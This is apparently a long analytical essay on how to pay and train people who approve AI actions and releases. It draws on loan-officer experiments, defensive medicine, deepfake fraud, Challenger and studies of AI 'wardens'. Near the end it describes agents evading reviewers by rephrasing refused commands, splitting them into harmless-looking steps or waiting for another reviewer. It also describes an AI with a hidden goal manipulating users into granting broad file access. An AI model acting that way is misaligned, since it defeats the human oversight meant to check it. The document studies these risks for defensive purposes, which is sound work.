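Making decisions more visible doesn't necessarily make reviewers stricter. If publishing every decision doubles the embarrassment of both unsafe approvals and needless refusals, the best approval threshold stays the same, although the reviewer has more reason to check. If colleagues notice every delay but few unsafe approvals are discovered, publishing decisions could make the reviewer more lenient.

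The audience's opinion of AI may matter as well. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, note that public officials use algorithms partly to justify difficult decisions, and that ethicists worry officials will follow bad advice because they fear punishment for departing from it. Similarly, a reviewer might approve a request they had doubts about because a monitor had marked it as safe. An audience that distrusts AI could have the opposite effect, leading a reviewer to reject good advice because it would be awkward to defend. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, point out that managers may expect others to value an algorithm's objectivity, but that people also tend to judge algorithms more harshly than humans for mistakes.

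Suppose a product team has a persuasive case for releasing a model on Friday, but a reviewer has found a test result that nobody can explain. If the reviewer's manager asks what the evidence was and respects a well-founded refusal even when the model later proves safe, the reviewer can protect their reputation by refusing approval. If the manager mostly remembers who delayed the release, a reviewer who cares more about their reputation will be easier to persuade.

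## What happens where approvers already have much to lose

Most participants in the experiments so far risked only a few dollars or some embarrassment in front of a researcher. Bank officers, doctors, accounts staff and rocket engineers approve things as part of their jobs, and a bad approval can bring a lawsuit or end a career. Their situation is closer to a professional reviewer's, but most of the evidence from these fields is observational.

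### Loan officers

The exception is a randomised experiment on bank staff. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) had 206 loan officers from Indian banks judge real applications from small businesses for unsecured loans of about $3,000 to $10,000. The median officer had ten years' experience. A bank had already processed every application, so the researchers knew which loans had gone bad. Each session contained six applications: four for loans that borrowers kept up with, one for a loan that defaulted and one that the bank had turned down. Officers had reported a similar mix in their everyday work.

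The researchers randomly assigned officers a pay scheme for each session. Earnings averaged about one and a half times the median officer's hourly wage. The table lists the three main schemes, in rupees per application, and what officers did under each.

| | Baseline pay | Penalty pay | Volume pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer approves a good loan | +20 | +50 | +20 |
| Officer approves a bad loan | 0 | −100 | +20 |
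| Officer refuses a loan | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Good loans approved | 78% | 75% | 87% |
| Defaulting loans refused | 28% | 39% | 19% |
| Applications the bank had turned down refused | 51% | 48% | 29% |
| All decisions correct | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| Bank's profit per approved loan | $693 | $801 | $648 |

The schemes differed greatly in how much they rewarded good judgement. Under baseline pay, an officer who approved all six applications without reading them earned 80 rupees, and one who judged every application correctly earned 100. Under penalty pay, approving everything or refusing everything earned nothing, and perfect judgement earned 200. Switching to penalty pay therefore raised the reward for judging correctly, rather than approving everything, from 20 rupees to 200. Under volume pay, perfect judgement earned less than approving everything, 80 rupees compared with 120.

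Penalty pay made officers work harder. They opened about 0.4 more sections of each loan file (the overall average was about five). In sessions where they had to pay for most sections out of an allowance they could otherwise keep, they spent nearly 60% more on information than officers on baseline pay.

It is less certain that they became better at recognising bad loans. They refused 39% of the loans that later defaulted, up from 28%, and approved almost as many good ones as before. If refusing a defaulting loan counts as a correct detection, d′ (how well they told bad loans from good ones) rose from about 0.2 to 0.4. But when Cole and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual officers and loan files, the increase in refusals of defaulting loans shrank from 11 percentage points to about 6 and was no longer statistically significant. The officers also did no better on the applications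 that the bank had turned down. If those count as bad loans too, d′ was about 0.5 under both schemes. The defaults are the cleaner test, since nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

The bank earned about $150 to $175 more per approved loan under penalty pay, after similar adjustments. So the penalty probably improved judgement a little, without causing many extra rejections of good loans. The gain was small for a tenfold increase in the reward for telling good loans from bad. Even on penalty pay, these experienced professionals approved six in ten of the loans that went on to default.

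Volume pay mostly lowered the officers' threshold for approval. They approved about eight percentage points more loans than on baseline pay, both good and bad. They did not approve everything, though the scheme paid them to, perhaps because they cared about their reputations. The bank's profit per application was no lower than under baseline pay, because most loans were good and interest rates were high. A low threshold can suit a lender, which can lose no more than the loan on any decision, but it would be a poor fit for a reviewer if one unsafe approval could do far more harm than many safe ones do good.

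Officers on volume pay also gave applications better risk scores, by about 0.15 standard deviations. An officer who wants to approve a loan may come to see it as safer, or may record it that way to justify the approval. But this result is fragile because the difference almost vanished when the researchers adjusted for individual officers and files.

Delaying pay by 90 days removed most or all of the extra effort that penalty pay produced. Officers on delayed penalty pay spent no more on information than officers on immediate baseline pay. The delay's effect on the quality of their decisions was less clear. A bank can't easily avoid such delays, since it has to wait to see which borrowers stop paying.

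Cole and colleagues also tried to strengthen the penalty for approving bad loans. Normally an officer's incentive pay for a session could not fall below zero, so someone who had already approved two bad loans might have little left to lose. Some officers therefore started with 200 rupees of their own that they could lose. These officers looked at slightly more information and approved slightly fewer loans, but neither change was statistically significant, and profits did not clearly improve.

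Effort varied more between officers than between pay schemes. An officer at the 75th percentile for effort opened about 45% more sections than one at the 25th, while Cole and colleagues put the effect of moving from baseline to penalty pay at 23%. Nobody in this experiment tried to persuade the officers, who never met the applicants, so the results are evidence about how penalties affect professional judgement, not about whether penalties protect it from a skilful advocate.

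### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

In medicine, researchers have studied liability more than any other stake. Defensive medicine means ordering tests, procedures or admissions of doubtful value to protect the doctor from a malpractice claim. Measuring it is hard because nearly all patients can sue. In the American military, however, active-duty personnel treated by military doctors on a base cannot sue for negligence, but their dependents can, and so can active-duty patients at civilian hospitals.

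Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to estimate how much liability adds to hospital care. To separate the effect of liability from other differences between military and civilian hospitals, they compared the gap between the two settings for active-duty patients, whose right to sue depends on where they are treated, with the gap for patients who can sue in either. They also used the closure of several base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue. Both methods suggested that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5%.

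The largest difference was in diagnosis. Patients who could not sue received 22% less diagnostic testing, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the research. Yet Frakes and Gruber found no sign that these patients fared worse, in either deaths or hospital readmissions.

A shifted threshold would produce this pattern. Suppose a doctor orders a scan whenever the chance of a serious illness seems above 5%. A possible lawsuit over a missed diagnosis gives the doctor more to lose by not scanning, so the doctor starts scanning at 3%. The extra scans all go to patients with a 3% to 5% chance of being ill, and most of these scans find nothing. The equivalent change in a reviewer would be acting on weaker signs of danger.

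Scans also give doctors information, so liability could have made doctors more accurate as well as more cautious. If it did, the benefit was too small to show up in these outcomes. Deaths and readmissions are crude measures, though, and soldiers are healthier than most patients, so a modest benefit remains possible. Military doctors are also more likely to be salaried, so they have less financial reason to order tests. Other research on liability has had mixed results, which depend partly on how researchers measure legal risk, according to *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates*.

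Liability may also lead doctors to do less. In a separate study of births in the military system, Frakes and Gruber found that doctors who were immune from lawsuits performed about 4% more caesarean sections. Gruber told MIT News that doctors who worry about "errors of commission", meaning harm they cause by acting, may treat patients less. Fear of a lawsuit seems to push doctors towards whichever choice is easier to defend, which usually means ordering a test but may mean waiting rather than operating.

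A reviewer of AI deployments who fears being sued might similarly ask for another round of evaluations. The delay may be worthwhile if those evaluations can detect the danger. Otherwise, the reviewer gets more documentation to show a court but learns nothing more about whether the model is safe.

### Staff who authorise payments

Employees who send out their company's money face people who are trying to deceive them. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive, supplier or colleague, often through a hacked email account, and asks for a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counted 24,768 such complaints in the United States' main system for reporting internet crime. The FBI puts the losses at $3 billion, or about $120,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost victims more. Business email compromise accounted for about 2.5% of all complaints in 2025 but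 14% of the money lost, based on totals reported in SecurityWeek.

One of the best-documented cases involved Arup, a British engineering firm. In January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The employee then joined a video call where the chief financial officer and all the other staff were deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated imitations of real people. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million), according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

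The employee was suspicious at first. Dezeen reports that, according to police, the other people on the call reassured him because they "looked and sounded just like colleagues he recognized". *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) recounts that the fraud came to light only when the employee checked with head office. The same check a week earlier would probably have prevented the loss. But it would have meant questioning an apparent order from a senior executive who had asked for secrecy, so the employee also had something to lose by refusing.

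Someone who moves HK$200 million to strangers presumably risks their job, but for two reasons, such cases don't show that high stakes fail to protect people.

The first is that nobody counts the refusals. An accounts clerk who deletes a fake invoice or hangs up on a fake executive has little reason to report it to the FBI. The 24,768 complaints could have come from 100,000 attempts or from 100 million, which would mean very different failure rates. A change in the number of complaints from year to year is also ambiguous, because fraudsters may have become more persuasive or just more numerous.

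The second problem is that fraudsters put more work into larger prizes. Suppose one clerk can authorise payments of up to $1,000 and another can authorise $25 million. The second has more to lose and is harder to fool by any method. A crude email deceives the first clerk 1% of the time and the second 0.2% of the time. An elaborate fake video call deceives the first 20% of the time and the second 10% of the time. If the call costs $50,000 to prepare, no fraudster will use it to steal $1,000, so the first clerk receives only emails. Against the second clerk, the call brings in an average of $2.5 million per attempt, compared with $50,000 for the email, so fraudsters use the call.

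The high-stakes clerk resists both methods better than the low-stakes clerk, yet fraudsters succeed against the high-stakes clerk 10% of the time and against the low-stakes clerk only 1% of the time. An investigator who compared only these rates could wrongly conclude that high stakes make people ten times easier to deceive. A company could make the opposite mistake if it saw its senior staff reject thousands of crude emails and assumed that they would also reject a good video call.

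More valuable approvals attract stronger persuaders, but an approval's value is different from what the reviewer personally stands to lose. Doubling a clerk's penalty for a mistaken payment doesn't make the payment worth any more to a thief. But employers tend to attach the heaviest penalties to the most valuable approvals, so penalties and value rise together in records of real decisions. To separate their effects, a researcher would have to vary the penalty while keeping the persuader's effort constant.

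### The decision to launch Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its seven crew. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas escaping through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had warned that the seals might not work in the cold. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, took detailed testimony about how the launch went ahead despite their warning.

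Thiokol acted as a reviewer that night, because NASA's managers had said they would not launch against its advice. On a conference call, its engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings reached at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26 degrees. Managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center disputed the recommendation. George Hardy said he was "appalled" by it. Lawrence Mulloy pointed out that NASA had no temperature rule for the joint, and testified that he may have said such a rule could delay the launch until April.

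Thiokol's team asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision and asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch. A NASA manager asked for objections when the call resumed, and no one raised any.

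The measurements had not changed in those thirty minutes, though Mason said that the discussion brought out a reassuring point from earlier tests, in which badly damaged O-rings had still sealed. But NASA's arguments had lowered Thiokol's threshold for approval by increasing the evidence it needed to refuse. Normally a contractor had to prove that its equipment was ready to fly. Lund testified that on that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that Thiokol couldn't. The link between cold and leaks was open to dispute because one earlier flight had shown gas leaking past a seal at 75 degrees. Under the reversed rule, the launch could go ahead on uncertain data that would normally have stopped it.

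The managers had something to lose whether or not they approved the launch. A disaster would wreck their company's reputation and possibly their careers. But NASA, a major customer, wanted to launch, and the Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position to accommodate NASA. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, some people also contend that a coming bid for a new booster contract weighed on the managers. Mason said that NASA's comments made little difference to his thinking.

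Refusing would immediately and certainly displease the customer, while the harm managers expected from a disaster depended on how likely they thought it was. Shuttles had flown 24 times, and both NASA and Thiokol had come to accept the risk of damage to the seals. A manager who put the chance of failure at 1% and cared only about his own position would have refused only if a disaster was more than 100 times as bad for him as an angry customer. As in the formula for the best threshold, even a huge penalty has little effect if the reviewer thinks it will almost certainly never be imposed.

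Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, did raise personal accountability. He told NASA's managers there that if something went wrong, he wouldn't want to have to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved the flight. This did not persuade them. His own managers were off the line at the time and did not hear him.

Four senior officials with the final say on the launch, including the launch director and the head of the shuttle programme, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said that he would not have launched if he had known. These officials had a great deal to lose, but that could not make them refuse a request when the people below them had settled the argument and passed up only the conclusion. A board that approves AI deployments may be in the same position if it sees a team's recommendation but not the disagreements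 behind it.

Challenger is a single case, and investigators studied it because it ended in disaster. No commission would have taken testimony if a contractor had given in to similar pressure before a flight that went well, or had held firm and delayed a flight unnecessarily. The case is good evidence that stakes can lead experienced people towards approval, but we can't use it to estimate how often that happens.

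### Drug reviews close to a deadline

Regulators who review new medicines face subtler pressure to approve them. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency has aimed to decide on most applications by set deadlines. Missing a deadline disappoints companies, patients and managers immediately, while any public blame for approving a dangerous drug may come years later. However, reviewers can also meet a deadline by refusing a drug or asking for more data.

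In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, such as withdrawal from the market or a new warning of the most severe kind. FDA staff disputed the data and found no reliable link in the agency's own records. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data and still found a link. Withdrawals are so rare that reclassifying a few drugs can change the result.

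Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li later studied informal deadlines for drug approvals in several countries. They found that approvals surged in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved at those times had more reports of serious side effects. They think regulators hurry to finish pending reviews before these dates.

If hurry is the cause, it could lower the standard for approval or leave too little time to find the problems. We can't tell which from these studies. Approval dates also weren't assigned at random. Drugs that raise difficult questions take longer to review, so they may be more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause harm afterwards. The surges before holidays are harder to explain this way, because how hard a drug is to review has no obvious connection with the calendar.

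### How far these cases apply to AI reviewers

Loan officers had about ten minutes for each application, and penalty pay improved their decisions partly by getting them to read more of each one. The reviewer of a new AI model may have weeks, so comparing the reviewer to a loan officer is reasonable. The comparison is weaker for a developer who has to answer a prompt every ten seconds. At that speed there may be nothing more to read, and a penalty can only make the developer refuse more prompts or turn the prompts off.

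The delay in payment matters especially for deployments. More than 90% of the defaults in the Indian data happened within five months, and a lender always finds out about them. The harm from a badly judged deployment could take longer to appear, and investigators might never trace it to the person who signed the approval. If delaying payment by 90 days was enough to cancel loan officers' extra effort, even though they knew the money would come, a distant and uncertain penalty will probably do even less to make a reviewer diligent. It might still make reviewers more cautious, since doctors practise defensive medicine even though any single decision is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

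Payment staff have some protection that reviewers of AI agents may not. A thief wouldn't stage a video call to steal $1,000, so attempts to steal small sums are mostly crude. An AI agent can write a detailed, well-tailored argument for any request with almost no effort. Reviewers would then face persuasion as strong for small approvals as for large ones, even though they give small approvals the least thought.

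An agent can also retry far more often than a company whose loan application has been refused. It could rephrase a refused command, split it into harmless-looking steps or wait for a different reviewer. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a dangerous request 2% of the time, and a heavier penalty halves that to 1%. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, an agent that tries 50 times will get an approval 64% of the time at the lower penalty and 39% at the higher one. With 200 attempts, the figures are 98% and 87%. A reviewer who remembers the earlier refusals should become suspicious long before then, but only if the attempts reach the same person in a form they recognise.

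## How to set incentives for people who approve AI actions and deployments

Money seems to help most when reviewers know how to check a request but don't bother. No published experiment appears to have tested a complete pay scheme for people who approve AI actions, so an employer has to rely on arithmetic and experiments on other tasks.

### When checking a request pays

A reviewer who cares only about money should check a request if

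chance it is unsafe × chance a mistake comes to light × gain in detection from checking × penalty > cost of checking

Suppose one request in 1,000 is unsafe, and the employer discovers one in five unsafe approvals. A reviewer who glances at requests catches 30% of the unsafe ones, while one who checks them properly catches 80%, so checking raises detection by 0.5. If a check costs the reviewer $2, or two minutes at $60 an hour, the penalty has to exceed

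$2 / (0.001 × 0.2 × 0.5) = $20,000

Few employers could impose a $20,000 penalty, but they can change the other terms in the calculation. If auditors found every unsafe approval, a $4,000 penalty would be enough. Reducing the cost of a check works just as well. The $2 is the cost to the reviewer, who may be a developer with other work to finish. If the employer sets aside paid time for checking, the reviewer may only have to put up with some tedium. If the reviewer would pay only 20 cents to avoid that tedium, the necessary penalty falls to $2,000.

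The reviewer's skill matters as much. If a reviewer can barely follow the scripts, so that checking raises the chance of detection by only 0.05, the penalty would have to be $200,000.

Most employers probably don't know how often mistakes are discovered. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies randomly sample AI-generated work and record whether a person reviewed it, what defects it had, how severe they were and when someone found them. A company that kept such records could estimate how many defects its reviewers miss and how long those defects stay hidden.

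### Test requests with known answers

Employers can make checking worthwhile at a much lower penalty by mixing in seeded test requests. Suppose 2% of the requests a reviewer sees are unsafe tests, and the employer scores every one. The tests alone make checking pay if the penalty exceeds

$2 / (0.02 × 1 × 0.5) = $200

This is a hundredth of the earlier figure, because the tests are 20 times as common as real dangers and a mistake on a test is always detected.

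Managers can also use tests to tell which reviewers are checking requests and which are only glancing at them. A reviewer who handles 4,000 requests a month would see 80 tests and catch about 64 by checking or 24 by glancing, a gap far too large to be luck. Mistakes discovered on real requests are too rare to distinguish the two kinds of reviewer so clearly.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends tracking how many seeded faults reviewers catch over time, and comparing how often they overrule a machine with how often it is wrong. It adds that someone who never overrules a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. That rule needs enough data, because when one request in 1,000 is unsafe, a careful reviewer who handles 200 a day will have no unsafe request to refuse on about four days in five.

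The tests have to look real. If reviewers can recognise a test by an invented folder name or an unfamiliar account, they have little reason to check anything else. Suppose they recognise three tests in four. A reviewer who only glances at everything else will catch 83% of all tests, while a careful reviewer who recognises none will catch 80%. The penalty needed to make careful checking worthwhile also rises from $200 to $800. An employer could base tests on real incidents and occasionally ask reviewers to guess which requests were tests. If they guess well, their scores are poor evidence of how carefully they check real requests.

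A test that presents a dangerous command with no explanation measures only whether the reviewer is paying attention. To measure whether an agent can persuade the reviewer, some tests should also include the best argument an agent can write for approval, and so should some safe requests.

Adding unsafe tests will probably make reviewers stricter as well as more attentive. In this example, they would see 21 times as many requests they should refuse, which has much the same effect in the formula for the best threshold as a 21-fold rise in the penalty. The search experiments that made targets more common for short periods had this side effect.

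To be fair to reviewers, employers should tell them that tests exist and use only tests they could answer correctly with the information and time available. A careful reviewer who gets four tests a day and catches 80% of them will still miss two or more on nearly one day in five, so a month's results are a better basis for pay than a day's. The software must also block the action in any test that a reviewer approves.

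### Why penalties have a ceiling

An employer who can't run tests might try a $20,000 penalty. Over a year, a careful reviewer in the example would handle 40,000 requests, approve eight of the 40 unsafe ones and lose an average of $32,000 in penalties. By luck alone, about one careful reviewer in five would lose nothing, and another one in five would lose $60,000 or more. Many would resign or demand much higher pay, and those who stayed might be those who underestimated the risk.

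With tests and a $200 penalty for each one missed, the reviewer would miss about 160 a year and lose the same $32,000. The totals match because both penalties are just large enough to justify a $2 check. But 160 small losses are far more predictable than one or two ruinous ones, so the employer could raise the salary to cover them or pay bonuses for correct decisions instead.

Raising a penalty beyond what the reviewer can pay also adds no incentive. If a reviewer can lose at most $5,000, then without tests a check is worth 50 cents to them, or half a minute of their time, however large the penalty in the contract. A large penalty that they can pay may lead them to refuse nearly everything.

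Heavy penalties also encourage people to hide mistakes. If only one in five unsafe approvals is discovered, a reviewer who reports their own mistake turns a 20% chance of losing $20,000 into a certainty. Yet a quick report may be the best way to limit the damage, for example by letting the employer change a stolen password before anyone uses it. Employers could waive the penalty for mistakes that reviewers report promptly. These effects on resignations, refusals and reporting are inferences from the incentives, not results from experiments with reviewers.

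Firms that sell human oversight also face a ceiling, which *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models formally. Bauer has a commercial interest in the subject because he founded and manages the compliance advisory firm Aegis Compliance and Strategies.

In the model, a firm promises to pay its client if AI-assisted work fails and the client can prove it. If clients can prove only half of all failures, the payment must be at least twice the loss to compensate them on average. But the promise is worth no more than the firm can pay or a court will enforce. English courts strike down a contractual penalty if it is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interests. Bauer supposes that keeping capable people behind the AI could count as such an interest, but only if these promises distinguish capable firms from others, which they can do only if courts enforce payments well above the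 loss.

Because of this circularity, the model has two stable outcomes for England. Courts enforce either the actual loss or, on Bauer's figures, four times that amount. If insurers withdraw cover and, for long enough, firms can pay less than about 1.8 times the value of a job, the model settles on the lower outcome and stays there even after insurers offer cover again.

Bauer's assumptions are open to doubt. He knows of no court that has recognised this interest, and he chose the model's figures to fit legal sources instead of estimating them from data. A court might also accept that a client had good reason to want competent reviewers without asking whether such promises work across the whole market. The tipping point depends on every contract setting the largest payment a court might allow, and Bauer shows it disappears if contracts set only the payment the market expects. Firms could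 also word their contracts to avoid the rule on penalties. Software checked part of the mathematics, but this can't show that courts behave as Bauer assumes.

The model covers contracts between firms, so its figures don't show how much an employer can fine a reviewer. Employers face the same general problem, though, because a mistake that is harder to prove requires a larger penalty, which is more likely to exceed what they can collect. Many countries also restrict what employers can deduct from wages.

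### Paying people to think for themselves

Employers can also reward independent thought directly. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider someone who can either accept an AI's answer or make the effort to find their own. If they want to earn as much as possible for their effort, they will accept the AI's answer when

AI's chance of being right ≥ their own chance − cost of effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

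Suppose a right answer earns $1, a wrong one costs $1, and a person values the effort of working out an answer alone at 20 cents. If they would be right 80% of the time alone, they should accept answers from any AI that is right at least 70% of the time, even if it is less accurate than they are. If the stakes are ten times higher, that threshold rises to 79%. Higher stakes thus reduce this overreliance but never quite remove it. Paying an extra 25 cents for each right answer the person works out alone would remove it at either level of stakes.

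Holstein and colleagues tested such a bonus on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Each person saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the photograph themselves. Everyone could earn at most £1.80 on top of a fixed fee, so the experiment varied what the money rewarded but not how much was at stake.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
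|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for a right answer without accepting the AI's | none | 3p | 6p |
| AI's answer accepted | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers on photographs where people usually beat the AI | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Chose to classify, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |

Both bonuses made people far less likely to accept the AI's answer, but based on the last row, some may have only pretended to work alone. One participant admitted taking the extra payment when the AI agreed with their view. People who gave the same answer as the AI didn't necessarily copy it, since both may have been right. But a bonus for independent work gave people a reason to click "solve" even when they had already decided to trust the AI.

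The targeted bonus looks more promising, though the evidence that it improved accuracy is weak. The paper reports very small p-values for the differences in accuracy, but the overall differences were only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which 60 people per group would not normally be enough to detect. The evidence for the large drop in accepted answers is much stronger. People with the targeted bonus also found the task more demanding and finished fewer photographs.

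Copying was possible because participants saw the AI's answer before making their own choice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends having reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. A reviewer of AI actions could first see the user's instructions and the proposed command, record a provisional decision, and then read the agent's argument and the monitor's verdict before making a final decision. The employer could score both decisions on test requests to see whether the argument had helped or misled the reviewer.

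### Choosing what to reward

Research on people working with AI offers little guidance on how much to pay. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies that used crowdworkers. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, usually for good performance, and some also deducted money for mistakes. Researchers mostly chose the amounts by rule of thumb. Only 12 studies discussed how pay might have affected the results, and the few that deliberately varied pay came to different conclusions.

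Some common incentive schemes would work badly for reviewers. One study paid a $5 bonus to anyone who was right more than 65% of the time. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and would earn that bonus.

Other studies picked one decision at random and paid people only if they got it right. An employer could do this with test requests and offer a fairly large sum for getting the chosen one right. Reviewers would have a reason to stay alert until the end of the shift, as participants did in some of the attention experiments when a single image could cost them $18. Nobody seems to have tried this with people approving AI actions.

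The table lists other choices that an employer has to make, and the evidence for each.

| Choice | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Announce the stakes before anyone argues for approval | Experiment: a bonus for fair sentencing reduced the influence of false statements only if people knew about it beforehand |
| Tell reviewers promptly whether they were right | Experiments: feedback helped people resist an AI that was always wrong, but made them trust one that had always been right |
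| Pay for each decision, and soon | Mixed: a 90-day delay removed most of the extra effort by loan officers, but paying per decision has not always reduced overreliance |
| Keep reviewers' pay apart from launch speed | Experiment: loan officers paid by volume approved more loans, both good and bad |
| Penalise false rejections as well as unsafe approvals | Inference from the formula for the best threshold |
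| Reward well-founded escalation, even if it finds nothing | Inference from the low ratings that supervisors give sceptical auditors when their suspicions prove unfounded |

An employer setting a price for each kind of error can start with what that error costs the company. Suppose an unsafe approval costs $100,000 on average and a false rejection costs $50. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, approving everything would cost an average of $100 per request, and refusing everything would cost about $50. The employer wants reviewers to weigh the risk of approving twice as heavily as the risk of refusing.

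If half of the test requests are safe and half are unsafe, penalties of $200 for approving an unsafe request and $100 for refusing a safe one would produce the same ratio. Copying the 2,000-to-one ratio of the company's losses would make reviewers far too strict, because unsafe requests are rare in real work but make up half of the tests. The calculation assumes that the tests are about as hard to judge as real requests of the same kind.

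Escalation, which means passing a request to someone with more expertise, gives an unsure reviewer an alternative to guessing. Reviewers may escalate everything if doing so has no downside for them, but if it counts against them, they may approve requests they don't understand. An employer could ask the expert whether the reviewer had good reason to be unsure and, if so, give the reviewer credit whether or not the request turns out to be dangerous. The expert should answer before anyone knows the outcome, because knowing it could bias their judgement.

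### Decisions to release a model

Much of this advice doesn't work for deployments. A company may release only a few models a year, and it can't easily insert a fake one into the process, because preparing the evidence takes weeks and many people would know it was fake. Serious harm may appear years later or never. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and other senior people still make the most consequential decisions.

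People who approve AI actions and deployments may gain a lot by saying yes. Suppose a committee member owns $5 million of the company's shares and expects a launch to raise their value by 2%. Approval is then worth $100,000 to that member, so a $20,000 bonus for good judgement is unlikely to change much. It would probably help more to choose some members who own no shares and whose pay and prospects don't depend on the product team. Postponing part of everyone's pay could make members more cautious but, judging by the loan officers, not more diligent.

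A company can still measure committee members' judgement by asking about events more common than disasters. Before each release, members could privately forecast whether outside testers will get past the model's safeguards within a month, or whether the company will have to withdraw an update within 90 days. With ten releases a year and ten questions about each, every member would make 100 forecasts a year for the company to score.

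The usual way to score these forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and members get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a member thinks the safeguards have a 30% chance of failing. If they say so, they can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If they say 10% to please the product team, they can expect 0.25. The difference is small, so the company would have to attach enough money or prestige to the scores to outweigh the benefit of pleasing colleagues. Some questions should also be about tests that will take place whether or not the company releases the model, because otherwise members could never be proved right about a model they refused.

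Members should submit their forecasts before discussing the case, so that nobody can adjust theirs to match the most senior person's. Whoever makes the final decision should see the full range of forecasts, not just the average, and each member's written reasons. The officials who launched Challenger never learned that the contractor's engineers had objected. Written reasons also helped students reject flawed AI suggestions, although many of the reasons were poor. Applying these practices to AI releases is a reasonable extension of the evidence, but it is untested.

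Reviewers catch more flaws when they judge independently of each other and of the product team. If two reviewers each miss 20% of serious flaws for unrelated reasons, both will miss 4%. But if the second sees the first one's approval and simply follows it half the time, both will miss 12%. An outside review firm may also want repeat business, so the product team shouldn't be able to choose it or decide whether to renew its contract.

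### Helping reviewers to recognise danger

A reviewer who can't recognise a danger needs help more than a larger penalty. Mitchell and colleagues recommend building deliberate pauses into agents' work, rotating reviewers, and training them to notice their own fatigue. They also want organisations to preserve reviewers' skills, arguing that people who rely on agents for long periods lose the abilities oversight requires. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests regular practice without the machine. In the checking formula, these measures make checks easier or help them catch more.

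An AI can help more directly by warning people when another AI may be manipulating them. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested this "warden" with 120 people. Each person made four decisions after talking to an AI: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to present to a board, and how much access to give a coding agent. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as persuading the user to open their entire home folder to it. Half the participants had a warden, which read the conversation and could send them private warnings but could not block anything.

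The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden reduced the AI's success rate by 39 percentage points in the coding task, 45 in the investment task and 38 in the board task. The 19-point reduction in the hiring task was not statistically significant.

Wachowiak and colleagues paid participants an ordinary wage and report no bonus for deciding well. The warden therefore made people harder to persuade without raising their stakes. Money had a smaller effect in the film-question studies, where it restored at most about a third of the accuracy that people lost by having a misleading AI. But the tasks and the amounts of money differ too much to compare the two effects fairly. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning reviewers a warden, a large bonus, both or neither.

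The warden also made people doubt honest AIs, reducing the share who made the right decision with a helpful AI by 8.6 percentage points on average. This matters much more outside the experiment, where manipulation should be rarer. Suppose 100 out of every 100,000 conversations involve a manipulative AI. At the rates in the study, a warden would prevent 35 bad decisions but cause nearly 8,600 others. Not all of those would be serious. In the coding task, people who became wary of a helpful agent usually gave it narrower access, such as a single file, instead of refusing.

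The warden in the study was a weaker model than the one it watched. In simulated conversations between AI models, a manipulative AI succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulative AI. But Wachowiak and colleagues found that single simulated users were poor substitutes for real people. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the content of the warnings and how much from the presence of a warden.

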